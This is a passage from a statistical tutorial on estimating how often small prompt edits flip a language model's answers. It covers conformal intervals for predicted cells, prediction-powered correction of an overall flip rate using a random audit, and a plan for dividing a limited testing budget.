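The networks did well mainly on changes that resembled the training data. Zhang and colleagues trace this to a single layer near the start of the part that makes the prediction. The layer's output has 328 dimensions, but accuracy did not change when they kept at most 32 directions, all estimated from the training data. The network predicts badly when a gene's response lies along some other direction. A low-rank model of a response grid has a similar limit. A rank-2 model can combine only two patterns, so it will miss a flip that fits neither.

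Zhang and colleagues also suggest judging which predictions to trust by measuring the distance from each predicted response to the nearest response in the training data. The absolute rank correlation between this distance and accuracy was about 0.81, and the tenth of predictions with the smallest distances were about twice as accurate as the average. The distance was a less reliable guide when the researchers removed whole families of related genes from the training data.

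The score can be computed only when the response has many parts, and a scan often records only whether the model passed or failed. A prompt tester could instead measure the distance from an untested edit to the nearest tested one, and trust the prediction more when that distance is small. But an embedding may place "smallest" close to "largest" despite their opposite meanings, and a wrong prediction would then look trustworthy.

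### Intervals for single cells

A conformal interval is a range around each prediction, with a width based on the predictor's errors on measured cells. Gui, Barber and Ma (2023), in *Conformalized matrix completion*, developed the method for grids with missing cells. Suppose a tester has picked 300 edits at random and measured the failure rate of each over ten runs:

1. Fit any predictor to 201 of the edits.
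2. Predict the other 99 and record how far each prediction is from the measured rate.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.15.
4. For each untested edit, report the prediction plus or minus 0.15.

If the tester chose the edits at random, the error for an untested edit is equally likely to rank anywhere among the other 99, so it has about a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest of the 100. This holds however bad the predictor is, because larger errors produce wider intervals.

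The guarantee holds only on average across untested cells, which is a serious weakness when flips are rare. If 5% of the edits cause flips, the intervals could be right for every harmless edit and wrong for every flip, and still cover 95% of the cells. To guarantee 90% coverage of the flips, the tester would have to calibrate the intervals on flips alone. That takes at least nine flips beyond those used to fit the predictor, which means about 180 more random edits at a flip rate of 5%.

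The interval also covers the result that ten runs would give, rather than the edit's true failure rate. An interval makes little sense for a single pass-or-fail result, but Gui and colleagues' method can give a set of possible results instead. For an uncertain edit, this set will often contain both "same" and "flip".

If some cells were more likely to be tested than others, the tester has to weight the errors. An error from a cell with probability p of being tested gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)/p. An error from a cell with a 10% chance counts nine times as much as one from a cell with a 50% chance, because it represents many more untested cells. Gui and colleagues prove that if the tester has to estimate these probabilities, the guaranteed coverage falls by at most the average error in the weights. The method can't handle a cell that had no chance of being tested, such as an edit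 the tester never put on the list.

### Correcting an overall rate

For an overall flip rate, the tester can correct the predictions with a random sample of real tests, which I will call the audit. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The formula is:

corrected rate = mean prediction for all edits + mean of (measured − predicted) in the audit.

Suppose the predictions for all 1,800 edits average 4%. The tester runs 200 random edits and 12 of them, or 6%, cause flips. The predictor gave these 200 edits an average of 4.5%, so it was 1.5 points too low. The corrected rate is 4% + 1.5% = 5.5%.

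Simply filling in the other 1,600 cells with predictions would have given 63 predicted flips plus 12 measured ones, or 4.2%. This estimate includes the predictor's bias in eight ninths of the grid. In *CollabEval*'s experiments, this kind of simple imputation did not give valid confidence intervals, and its estimates were sometimes less accurate than the average of the measured results alone.

The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is poor. But with only 200 tests, a 95% interval around 5.5% would run from roughly 2.5% to 8.5%, so the 1.5-point shortfall could be due to chance.

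The same result can be written as 6% − (4.5% − 4%). The audited edits happened to have a slightly higher predicted risk than average, so the formula lowers the measured rate by half a point. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) describes a version that multiplies this adjustment by a number λ. Setting λ = 1 gives 5.5%, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the predictions and gives the audit's 6%. Any λ fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, and a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as the audit alone.

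The tester gains more precision when the predictions correlate more strongly with the results. With a correlation of 0.64 and the best λ, the interval is 23% narrower, and 200 tests give the same precision as more than 300 without predictions. The gain is much smaller when flips are rare. At a flip rate of 5%, risk scores with an AUC of 0.75 have a correlation of only about 0.2 with the results, which narrows the interval by about 2%. The audit is then useful mainly because it removes the predictor's bias.

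*CollabEval* had better predictors because it could use other models' scores on the same prompts. On average across five benchmarks, testing 45% of the prompts with predictions gave as precise an estimate as testing 60% without them. When only a small share of prompts had been tested, predictions made the confidence intervals more than 20% narrower on average.

The method has several conditions:

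- The tester must choose the audit edits at random, without regard to their likely results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on the method assumes a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results, though extensions exist for other plans.
- The predictor must not learn from the audit results it is checked against, or its errors will look too small. With few tests, the tester can split the audit into, say, five parts and predict each part with a model fitted to the other four.
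- The usual confidence intervals need a fairly large audit with enough flips. If the 200 edits in the example had caused no flips, the formula would give 4% − 4.5% = −0.5%. In that case the 3/n rule is better, and it puts the flip rate at no more than about 1.5%.

### How to divide the tests

Suppose a tester can afford 500 of the 1,800 tests, and the model is deterministic, so one run per edit is enough. (Otherwise, each apparent flip needs repeated runs.) Of the 1,800 edits, 60 change the task and should change the answer. A reasonable plan is:

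1. Run all 60 edits that change the task, since predictors do worst on edits like "max" to "min" and the tester has to check the new answers anyway.
2. Run a random audit of 200 of the other 1,740 edits, two at each position where possible, with the kinds of edit balanced as in PromptEval.
3. Fit the predictor and compare it with the simple baselines, using results that it has not seen.
4. Run the 180 untested edits with the highest predicted risk.
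5. Run the 60 most uncertain of the remaining edits, such as those on which two predictors disagree or those that are unlike any tested edit. Predictions in the middle of the range are also good candidates. VEFill's errors were largest for changes that it predicted would have a moderate effect.

If the predictor is no better than the baselines in step 3, the tester should either switch to the best baseline or use the remaining 240 tests for a larger audit.

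If the flip rate is 5% and the AUC is 0.75, about 77 flips would fall outside both the audit and the 60 edits that change the task. The 180 riskiest edits would include about 29 of those flips, compared with nine in a random selection of the same size. More than 40 flips would probably remain among the 1,300 edits that the tester never ran. The plan gives a fair estimate of the flip rate and a list of real failures, but it can't show that any particular untested edit is safe.

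The report on the scan should keep the groups apart:

| Edits | Number | Result | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should change the answer | 60 | Measured | The exact number of wrong responses |
| Random audit | 200 | Measured | An estimated flip rate for the other 1,740 edits |
| High risk or uncertain | 240 | Measured | A list of flips, but no flip rate |
| Not run | 1,300 | Predicted | A predicted risk for each edit |

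The tester combines the first two rows to estimate the overall error rate. If the model responds wrongly to 20 of the 60 edits that change the task, and the corrected flip rate for the other 1,740 is 5%, the total is about 20 + 87 = 107 wrong responses, or 5.9% of the 1,800 edits.

Each predicted cell in the response grid should have a visible mark and, where possible, an interval. Zhang and colleagues warn that people may treat accepted predictions as measurements, although some of these predictions are wrong. Without the marks, a later reader could easily mistake a predicted "same" for a test that the model passed.
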